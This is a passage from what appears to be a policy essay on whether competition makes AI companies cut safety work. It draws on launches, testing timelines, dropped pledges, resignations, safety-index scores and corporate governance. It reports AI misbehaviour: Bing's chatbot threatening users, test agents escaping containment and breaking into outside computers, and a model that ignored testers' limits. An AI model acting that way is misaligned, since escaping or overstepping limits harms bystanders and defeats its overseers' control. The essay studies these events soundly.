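The conditions depend heavily on who gets hurt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes accidents that harm a company's customers from those that harm other people, and small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost over $100 million. Customers who are harmed can demand a better product or buy from another company, so the market gives companies some of the same incentive to prevent accidents that lawsuits do. Bystanders can't apply this pressure because they aren't customers.

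Competition can even lead companies to take too much care to prevent accidents that harm their customers. If two products are close substitutes, a small improvement in safety can win many customers from a rival, so a company may spend more on the improvement than it is worth to society. If AI models become harder to tell apart, this could encourage companies to compete on reliability. AI companies say that safety attracts customers, and they may well be right about failures that harm those customers.

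The same theoretical literature identifies two forces that work in the other direction. Companies tend to take too little care when buyers cannot see how safe a product is. They may also spend less on safety research when they have more competitors, because the research costs the same however many customers a company has. Suppose a safety method costs $100 million to develop and adds $1 to the profit on each customer. A company with 150 million customers would pay for it, but if five companies divided those customers equally, none would pay for it alone.

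An AI programming tool that introduces a fault into a widely used computer system would cause an enormous accident, but the system's owner would be the developer's customer and might be able to sue. In another example from the same paper, a model escapes to outside servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. The victims might all be people who had never bought anything from the developer. Competition for customers gives the developer a strong reason to prevent the first accident but almost no reason to prevent the second.

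AGI could make both kinds of accident worse. A system that does most of a bank's work would make more visible mistakes, and the bank would pay for reliability. But the system would also have more ways to harm people outside the bank, some of which the bank might never notice. The airline record is therefore most relevant to AGI's everyday failures, while the emissions tests are more relevant to harms that customers do not feel.

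### What liability and insurance would change

Liability gives bystanders some of the power that customers already have, but it is a weak deterrent when a company could not pay for the harm, as section 2 explained. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that studies of companies that risk polluting land or water have found strong evidence that liability deters such companies less, and have also found that compulsory insurance can reduce the harm.

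Insurance can help because the company pays in advance. The insurer charges a yearly premium to cover a possible disaster and can lower it if the company takes precautions. It can also inspect the company, refuse to cover it or insist on particular tests. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident and may become careless, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes people safer only if the insurer's demands outweigh this effect.

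Competition makes that harder. Suppose a four-week test would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. The test would save society $5 billion on average. A company that could pay at most $200 billion would save itself only $100 million. In section 3's example, a four-week delay costs the leading company about $1 billion, so it skips the test.

Now suppose the law requires the company to insure the first $500 billion of harm, and the premium equals the insurer's average payout. The test lowers the premium by $250 million. With the company's own $100 million, the total saving is $350 million, still far less than the $1 billion it would lose by letting a rival get ahead.

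A single insurer that covered every frontier company could require all of them to run the test, so none would lose its place. If the delay cost each company only $200 million in postponed sales, the $350 million saving would more than cover it. In this example, the premium alone would not have been enough, and the insurer makes the companies safer mainly by imposing a common rule.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends a similar approach. Governments would require frontier companies to insure only against catastrophes, and would encourage the creation of a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. They would also ban pure captives, insurers owned by the company they cover, because a company that insures itself is only moving its own money. The paper's author works for an AI underwriting company that could profit if insurance became compulsory,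 although the company did not fund the research.

A mutual would give each AI company a financial reason to worry about its rivals' safety, because members would share the cost of one another's disasters. But the members might also agree to demand little of one another, as the German carmakers did, particularly if none of them expected a disaster soon. Insurers have also sometimes set prices too low to win business, and nobody has a long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. If the insurer in the example thought the danger was a tenth as large, the test would lower the premium by only $25 million.

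The size of the possible losses is a more basic limit on insurance. An insurer that promises $500 billion but can't pay it is itself judgment-proof. Governments could cover losses above a certain amount, but companies and insurers would then have less reason to prevent the largest disasters. An insurer would never pay claims for a catastrophe that destroyed it along with everyone else, so if it cared only about its profits, it would have no reason to charge for that risk.

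## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

Evidence from other industries suggests that competing AI companies will guard against faults their customers notice but neglect dangers nobody has seen yet. The companies' own record is a more direct test of premise 3, that companies take less care in order to move faster. A case supports the premise if, because of a rival, a company did less to find or prevent harm than it otherwise would have. Reporters and employees have often shown that a company did less. Evidence about why is scarcer, and is mostly timing and what people at the companies say.

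### The launches of early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It drew so many users that Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks, The New York Times reported. On 6 February 2023 Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, and the next day Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, presented one for its search engine Bing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

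Within days of its launch, Bing's chatbot threatened users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft said that long conversations confused the model, and it limited them to five questions each. It also argued that a new kind of product like this could improve only if the public used it. Bloomberg reported that Google employees who tried Bard before its launch called it a liar and asked the company not to release it, and that a manager overruled a risk assessment that had found it was not ready. Google responded that responsible AI remained a top priority, and it labelled Bard an experiment.

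The rivals in these launches were clear, and Nadella was proud of the pressure he had put on Google. But the harm was slight, and both companies could change their chatbots within days of a complaint. In the model by Choi and colleagues, early release makes most sense under these conditions, because public use serves as a test. OpenAI still defends broad release on similar grounds. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI with cars, which became safer through better roads and seat-belt laws while people kept driving. A quick launch can therefore reflect a belief about safety as well as fear of a rival. This defence does not work for a model whose first serious failure would be irreversible.

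### Shorter tests at OpenAI

OpenAI presented its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, The Washington Post reported that employees were given about a week to test the model for abilities that could cause catastrophic harm, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

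The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, later alleged in a lawsuit that Altman had brought the launch forward to beat Google's new Gemini model. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. The launch date is consistent with the allegation, but OpenAI may also have planned only a week of tests from the start and picked the date to get press coverage before Google did.

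In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had once taken months. People familiar with the tests blamed competition with rivals including Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI's reply could be right, because a shorter test can be just as careful. If ten people needed two months to put 5,000 questions to a model and read the answers, and software now does the same work in a day, the company loses nothing by finishing sooner. But automated tests cover only the questions that somebody has already thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the testing. A week-long automated test would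 probably miss such abilities, which are the ones that worry people most about AGI.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, asks outside experts to grade AI companies. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), two of the reviewers judged that OpenAI's tests covered the broadest range of risks of any company. But OpenAI had disclosed that outside testers finished some of their tests only after its own staff had been using the model widely for a while. No other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, so OpenAI's rivals may have done the same or worse.

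OpenAI declared a "code red" in December 2025 in response to Google's Gemini 3 (Transformer, *The problem with DeepSeek*). According to press reports of an internal memo, Altman told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and to postpone other projects, including advertising and AI agents for shopping and health. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the model had been in preparation for months and that the code red was not the reason for its release date.

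In this case the rival's role is certain, but the memo postponed other products, not safety tests. The code red is therefore better evidence of how competition affects what companies build than of how it affects the care they take in testing. A health assistant might have helped many people, and OpenAI put it off because users could switch to Gemini. The delay did little harm, since OpenAI announced a health service the following month.

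### A model without published safety tests

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its v3.2 model in the same week as OpenAI's code red. The company said the model came close to the best American ones. Its documentation did not mention any safety tests before release. Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results, but that releasing the model without testing it would be extremely irresponsible.

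The omission matters more for DeepSeek than it would for OpenAI, because v3.2 is an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take it back. Hashim gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that people discovered could produce child sexual abuse material. It still circulates widely, even though its distributors withdrew it. He thought v3.2 itself was probably not capable enough to be dangerous.

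There is little evidence that a rival was the reason DeepSeek published no safety results for its December 2025 model. DeepSeek knew how to run safety tests, because it had published results for an earlier model, R1, with a peer-reviewed article in *Nature* that September. It may have skipped the tests in December to save time, or it may have run them and seen no advantage in publishing the results. It did not reply to the Future of Life Institute's survey the following year, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

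Hashim feared that DeepSeek's silence would strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners, since they could argue that another dangerous model makes little difference if others already exist. OpenAI had put a version of this argument into its safety policy eight months earlier.

### Safety policies with exceptions for rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on models that could cause severe harm. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

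The reasoning resembles the cancellation effect from section 4. If a rival has already released a model that helps criminals build a weapon, OpenAI's safeguards prevent little, because the criminals can use the rival's model. This argument is persuasive when the two models are equally dangerous and equally easy to get, but much less so if the rival's model is worse or the police shut it down.

A policy of matching rivals can even discourage racing. In the original game in section 4, a company gains by speeding up while its rival is careful, but ends up worse off than before if the rival speeds up too. A company that expects its rival to respond quickly therefore does better to stay careful. But this works only if companies can see one another's safeguards. If DeepSeek tested v3.2 thoroughly and told nobody, its rivals could wrongly assume it had been careless and relax their own rules.

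Anthropic went further than OpenAI. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause developing and deploying a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made no sense to bind only Anthropic "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*). The company now promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development only if it was ahead of them and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

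GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem. The danger depends on what all frontier developers do, so Anthropic could pause and fall behind without making the world much safer. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

When Anthropic replaced its old policy, it added regular reports on the risks of its models, a roadmap for safety work and reviews by outsiders. The October 2024 version had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. The edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still had an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

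Of all the cases, this is the best evidence that competition weakened a safety measure, because the company itself gave competition as a reason. The admission was embarrassing because Anthropic's leaders had for years presented the pledge as proof that the company would withstand market incentives to rush, according to TIME, as cited in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Still, a company would rather blame its rivals than its own wish for revenue, and Anthropic was under other pressures at the time. Firstpost quotes its complaint that politicians had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety. The US Department of Defense was also threatening the company in a dispute over military uses of its models, although dropping a promise about training seems unlikely to have settled that dispute.

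Anthropic also had a more technical reason. According to AiNews, Anthropic had recognized in its original policy that one company might be unable to build some future safeguards alone, particularly against hackers working for a foreign state, and had relied on governments to help. Without that help, its old rules would have required it to pause indefinitely, even if it had no competitors. But how much an indefinite pause would hurt a company depends largely on its rivals, since a monopolist could wait for years and still keep its customers.

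Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. One reviewer said Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge had undermined safety policies across the industry. The timing only partly supports this, since OpenAI had made its rules conditional on rivals' behaviour ten months earlier.

### Resignations and warnings

Several employees of AI companies, who can see decisions that outsiders cannot, have resigned in protest. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, days after the launch of GPT-4o. He had co-led the team working on how to control AI much more capable than people. He wrote that safety had become a lower priority than "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

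The most widely read resignation came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon said that many at OpenAI had not taken the stakes to heart. Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quotes him as saying that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Section 1 called this reasoning benevolent preemption.

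Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic to speak. He left after four months, two months before he would have received any, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That makes his sincerity hard to doubt, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. In the same interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. But he feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing their models. He also thought excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing on.

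His resignation is therefore strong evidence that people at a frontier company feel they are in a race, but only weak evidence that the race has already reduced Anthropic's testing. Four months is also a short time to see a company break its own rules, especially for someone whose job was training models.

Fortune (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of what Coxon wrote. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making models behave as intended. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) adds that Hubinger said the company had no plan yet. If so, Anthropic is training stronger models before it knows how to make the strongest ones safe. That would be very careless by any ordinary standard, but we can't tell from Hubinger's remark whether Anthropic would have a plan if it had no rivals,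 because the problem may just be very hard.

Jon Benton, who left Anthropic at about the same time, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety", according to Business Standard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also warned that without enough safeguards, AI might within 6 to 12 months be able to direct swarms of agents powerful enough to take over large parts of the internet. He and several of his competitors wanted the industry to slow down. Anthropic said publicly that it put safety before speed when the two conflicted. This is hard to reconcile with Coxon's account unless the company thought the two seldom conflicted.

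### Whether competition explains the test agents' escapes

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the most serious of these incidents was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of trouble and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times.

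OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. It also said it had published reports, warned organisations and strengthened safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

Even if Bonta proves everything he alleges, that won't necessarily show that competition was the cause. A company without rivals might also want to grow fast or save money on monitoring. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic's agents also escaped, which could mean that capable agents are hard for anyone to contain. It could equally mean that both companies were rushing because they were racing each other.

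The escapes happened during tests of how well the models could break into computers. OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards it puts on its products, because testing with them on would have understated the danger. A company that cared nothing for safety would have had less reason to run these tests, but OpenAI didn't run them securely enough. Competition could have contributed, since building a more isolated environment and watching it around the clock takes engineers and time. A company new to such tests could also have underestimated its own models. Records of what OpenAI's security staff asked for before the summer, and why managers agreed or refused, would be better evidence of the cause than anything now public.

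### When companies held back

Companies have also given up sales or time for safety. In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them without human help. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of such flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run. In June, Anthropic publicly released a related model with more safeguards.

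OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model while it strengthened the safeguards, Business Standard reports. In late September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits testers set. The same month, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

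These decisions contradict a strong version of premise 3, in which companies under competitive pressure always sacrifice caution. In section 3's example, a month with the best model was worth about $1.1 billion, and companies risked losing sums of that size. But the decisions fit the version that evidence from other industries supports. A model that helps criminals break into banks, or that ignores its instructions, would soon do visible harm, and investigators could trace much of it to the developer. Many of the victims would be the developer's customers.

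Holding back may also have cost less than it seems. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a report on how Anthropic questions job candidates about money, notes that it is unclear whether the company's restrictions on Mythos reduced its revenue. Limited access can make a product more desirable, and a reputation for caution may attract banks and hospitals as customers. Holding back was expensive but not ruinous for OpenAI, which released another flagship model on 17 November and so went without a new one for several weeks longer than planned.

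Anthropic's lead probably made it easier to be careful. Mythos was far better than rival models at finding software flaws, and Polborn's summary of the earlier racing models, in section 4, implies that a company so far ahead would take more care. A company that had just lost customers to a better model might have decided differently. Meta's delay is harder to explain this way because Meta was behind. However, outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was due to safety, since a company whose model is not good enough yet also has an incentive to say that it is being careful.

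OpenAI also shifted computing power to safety work. The Los Angeles Times reports that the company said it was "investing significantly more" so that it could intervene more quickly when models misbehave. Because chips are scarce, the shift is stronger evidence of care than a new policy document. Its importance depends on how large it is and whether it lasts. In 2023 OpenAI promised Leike's team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but people familiar with the team's requests told Fortune in 2024 that the company had never delivered it.

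### The race to the top

Anthropic answers premise 3 by arguing that competition can improve safety, which its leaders call a "race to the top". According to this argument, businesses want models they can control, because a bank cannot use an assistant that invents account balances or follows instructions hidden in a stranger's email. The company with the most controllable models therefore wins customers, and its rivals have to become more careful to win them back. Employees who care about safety can also move to the careful company, which gives its rivals another reason to copy it. Amodei has cited research into what happens inside AI models, which he says other companies took up following Anthropic's example.

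The race-to-the-top argument requires the careful company to stay at the frontier, because few customers would choose a very safe model that was two years out of date, and rivals would have no need to imitate its developer. A company that believes the argument therefore has its own reason to keep up with the fastest developers, which adds to the pressure on the others. The overall effect on safety depends on whether rivals copy the company's precautions more than they respond to its speed.

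The spread of safety policies among AI companies looks like a success, though governments were also pushing for them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind released a similar policy in May 2024. Britain had asked the leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised such policies at a summit in Seoul a few days after Google DeepMind released its own. More recently, the Future of Life Institute linked a new round of policy updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

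Law does not fully explain which companies publish safety policies. Four of the nine companies that the institute graded in 2026 have not published one. Three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are Chinese, but the fourth, Mistral, is French and must obey EU law. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add the safety controls they need, and that it is also dangerous for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone.

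The Future of Life Institute's scores provide a rough test of whether rivals have moved towards Anthropic. The earlier scores in the table come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). A score of 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Distance below Anthropic, 2025 | Distance below Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | – | – |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
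| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.34 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | 2.02 | 1.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | 2.27 | 2.19 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | 1.41 | 2.01 |

Five of the six rivals came closer to Anthropic, as the argument predicts. But Anthropic hardly moved, so there was little sign that the leader had to keep improving to stay in front. xAI became much worse while competing in the same market. Most of the gains are small enough that changes in the index could explain them, since it added indicators during the year and lets reviewers decide how much weight to give each one.

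Another weakness of the index as a test is that its reviewers rely mainly on what companies publish and cannot check most of it, so a company can raise its score by writing better documents. Anthropic's score did not fall in the year it gave up its promise to pause. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This may make the grades harsher, but it would not obviously affect year-to-year changes.

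The grades for different kinds of risk fit the pattern from other industries better than they fit a general race to the top. For current harms, which customers and journalists can see, Anthropic received a B- and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. For existential safety, which covers plans to keep control of AI much more capable than people, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, Google DeepMind received a D, and every other company failed. Fortune (2025) had reported only Ds and Fs in that category six months earlier. The two categories may differ in difficulty, and reviewers may differ in how strictly they grade, so the comparison is only suggestive. But customers have rewarded companies for controllable models for several years, and this seems to have done little to improve preparations for AGI.

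Future of Life Institute (2026) describes its index as a counterweight to competitive pressure because it makes safety practices easy to compare. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. He cited the fact that five of the nine companies had answered it, after almost no interest at first.

A better example of imitation began in September 2026, when Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators employee-like access and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would send researchers to work inside the company. Altman's quick agreement suggests that OpenAI was matching its rival's standard. But OpenAI also said publicly that the assessments supported its commitments under a White House accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI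 pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, and California filed its lawsuit on the same day. OpenAI might have invited the evaluators without Anthropic's example, or agreed to Anthropic's idea because it expected the government to demand something similar.

### Telling competition apart from other causes

In nearly every case, several explanations fit the facts. A company may run short tests because of rivalry, better software or managers who do not believe in the danger. It may break a promise because of rivalry, politics or a technical problem nobody could solve. Careful decisions are just as hard to explain, because they can come from fear of lawsuits or a wish to please customers. The companies also face similar competition, so comparing them reveals little about what any of them would do without it.

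The timing of rivals' releases could help researchers estimate how much competition shortens testing, because a company does not control that timing. Suppose a company plans 30 days of tests for each of its models. If the tests last 28 days on average when no rival releases anything and 20 days when a rival launches a strong model partway through, competition has probably shortened them by about eight days. Better testing software could not explain that difference, since it would shorten the tests in both situations. Researchers would need both the planned and the actual dates, and companies do not normally publish either. Periods without a rival release may also be rare, because companies now release flagship models so often.

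Researchers would need to measure quality as well as dates, as in the study of protein structures. They could count the dangerous behaviours found after release that the planned tests would have caught. If hurried models had no more of these than other models, the lost days would not have mattered much. This measure would miss rare catastrophes, because there may be none to count until it is too late. To study that risk, researchers could look at inputs, such as the share of computing power and staff that a company gives to safety before and after a rival overtakes it.

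An internal message in which a manager cancels a test because of Gemini's launch date would be far stronger evidence than the launch date alone. California's lawsuit may uncover such messages, if they exist. OpenAI's four new evaluators could also help. One of them, Transluce, plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA* (2026).

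That study could reveal whether a rival's release changes the decision, if Transluce sees enough such decisions. Such access can be narrow. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research, another of the organisations, may examine only the models, periods and questions the two have agreed on, and may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI has promised not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can publish its own conclusions. But OpenAI can limit which supporting evidence Apollo makes public, so outsiders may have to take a finding about competition largely on trust.

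## Whether charters, trusts and public-benefit law hold against investors

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because the pledge was part of a company policy that it could rewrite. A commitment built into a company's legal structure is harder to abandon, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to make one. If such commitments can hold against investors who want faster growth, missions may restrain companies more than premise 4 allows.

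### Whom directors work for

A company's stakeholders are everyone its decisions affect, including staff, customers, suppliers, lenders, neighbours and shareholders. Most rely on contracts and regulations for protection. For example, a supplier can sue over an unpaid bill, and a worker over unpaid wages. But under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, shareholders normally elect the directors, and the directors of an ordinary company must run it for the shareholders' benefit.

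Directors can still be generous to others if they can plausibly argue that the company will gain in the long run. A supermarket can give unsold food to a shelter because the gift improves its reputation, and judges rarely second-guess such decisions. The founders of Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, tried to protect its culture of public service against eBay, which owned 28% of the shares. But in 2010 a Delaware court struck down one of these measures because directors of a for-profit company could not put that culture ahead of the value of the shares.

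Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Twitter as another example in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. He says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum, because he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth.

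### What a public benefit corporation must do

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. They must also consider the people the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Suppose releasing a model would earn shareholders $2 billion but cause an expected $3 billion of harm to outsiders, none of which the company would have to pay for. The directors of an ordinary company would struggle to justify holding the model back. The directors of a public benefit corporation could hold it back, but they could probably also release it, because the law doesn't specify how much weight to give each group's interests. Delaware law protects their decision if they are well informed, have no conflict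 of interest and don't choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Enforcement is weak mainly because the people with the most reason to complain cannot sue directors for failing to balance these interests. Only shareholders can, and they need to own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million. Someone harmed by an AI model could sue over the injury, but not over the directors' failure to weigh her interests before the model's release.

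The $2 million threshold is low for a company of Anthropic's size. At its opening price in November 2026, about 18,000 shares would have been enough, so a charity could buy them and sue on behalf of the public purpose. It would still have to prove that no sensible person would approve the directors' decision. Most other shareholders would have little reason to help, since winning might lower the value of their shares.

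The law therefore gives directors much more freedom to act carefully, but puts little pressure on them to do so. They must report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have promoted the public benefit, but they have wide freedom to choose how to measure it. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley may be so convinced they are helping humanity that they do not ask the right questions about how to measure it.

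There is little precedent at the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic. Listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, is a useful comparison, although it was an ordinary company. It held a private certificate of social responsibility when it listed in 2015. Two years later, under pressure from investors, its board replaced the chief executive, and the company gave up the certificate rather than become a public benefit corporation.

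Google's founders, by contrast, kept voting control after the company listed in 2004 with the motto "Don't be evil", so investors could not overrule them. But within seven years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, American regulators accused Google of deceiving users about their privacy. Google settled without admitting wrongdoing. Founder control can keep investors from changing a company's mission, but it doesn't ensure that the founders follow it.

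### OpenAI's promises and what became of them

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with no shareholders. By 2019 it needed more money for computing than it could raise in donations, so it created a capped-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. The nonprofit would get everything beyond the investors' caps.

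OpenAI's 2018 Charter had already gone further than a limit on profits. It promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival and assist it, which would mean giving up the race. The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI has not publicly invoked this clause. It would have to decide that a rival was both close to AGI and careful enough to deserve help, and its managers would have an incentive to find fault with the rival's safety work. OpenAI would also give up more by stopping as AGI got closer. If it had a 40% chance of winning a prize worth $1 trillion, stopping would cost its shareholders $400 billion on average, unless the rival agreed to share its profits. The clause would be more credible if OpenAI and its rivals agreed to share profits before they knew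 who would be ahead.

The hardest test of the nonprofit's control came in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this, but nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

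The dispute was about trust in Altman, and the board did not claim to have found a particular danger in a model. Still, it showed that the board could dismiss a chief executive but could not make the staff stay, a weakness that no charter could easily fix. Competition made the staff's threat to leave credible, because a well-funded company was ready to hire everyone the next day.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and abolished the cap on investors' returns. Investors now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the business, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It also appoints the business's directors and can remove them.

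A simplified example shows what the foundation gained and lost. Suppose investors had put in $20 billion, with returns capped at ten times that sum, and nobody else held shares:

| Final value of the company | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | nothing | $52 billion |
| $1 trillion | $800 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

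The stake is worth more than the cap if the company ends up worth less than about $270 billion. The cap is worth far more if AGI makes the company enormously valuable, which is the outcome OpenAI designed the cap for. The right to extra shares would narrow the difference. OpenAI could argue that it would never have reached such a value if the cap had put investors off. If so, competition for capital helped end the strongest promise any frontier company had made to share its profits.

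The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, let OpenAI restructure on several conditions. On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can order OpenAI to halt a model's release. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

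The condition on safety decisions is stricter than ordinary public-benefit law, which requires directors to balance profit against the mission. It also has a better-placed enforcer, because an attorney general can act without owning shares. But officials usually learn about a decision after directors have made it, and someone has to decide whether it counts as a safety question. Directors could, for example, treat a launch date as purely commercial even if it determines how much time testers have.

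At the time of the restructuring, the foundation and the business had almost the same board members. The foundation also has a financial reason to let the business grow. If halting a model lowered the value of the foundation's $130 billion stake by 10%, the foundation would have $13 billion less for medical research and its other causes.

Foundations sometimes use their powers over a business. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has controlled the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk for decades with a little over a quarter of its shares, because those shares carry extra votes. In October 2025 it forced out the chairman and several other directors after disagreements over how quickly the company should change. Novo Nordisk had been losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and the foundation wanted faster change. A charity that controls a frontier AI company could also use its power to make the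 company move faster.

A critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) thought that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the conditions of the 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to list on the stock market at a good price. The conditions would then hold only if the attorneys general were willing to refuse.

### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its charitable purpose. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese review of the case, explains that the court has not ruled on whether it did so. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had brought his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding two days later. Under the verdict form, jurors who found the claims late were to skip the question of whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

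OpenAI won this part of the case, but the court did not endorse its restructuring. Musk asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal immediately. When Mondaq published its review, the judge had not granted one and Musk had not appealed.

The case has moved on to whether OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing its rivals. The judge has appointed a mediator and expressed doubts about these claims, citing the fierce competition in AI. That competition also strains OpenAI's mission.

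### Who controls Anthropic

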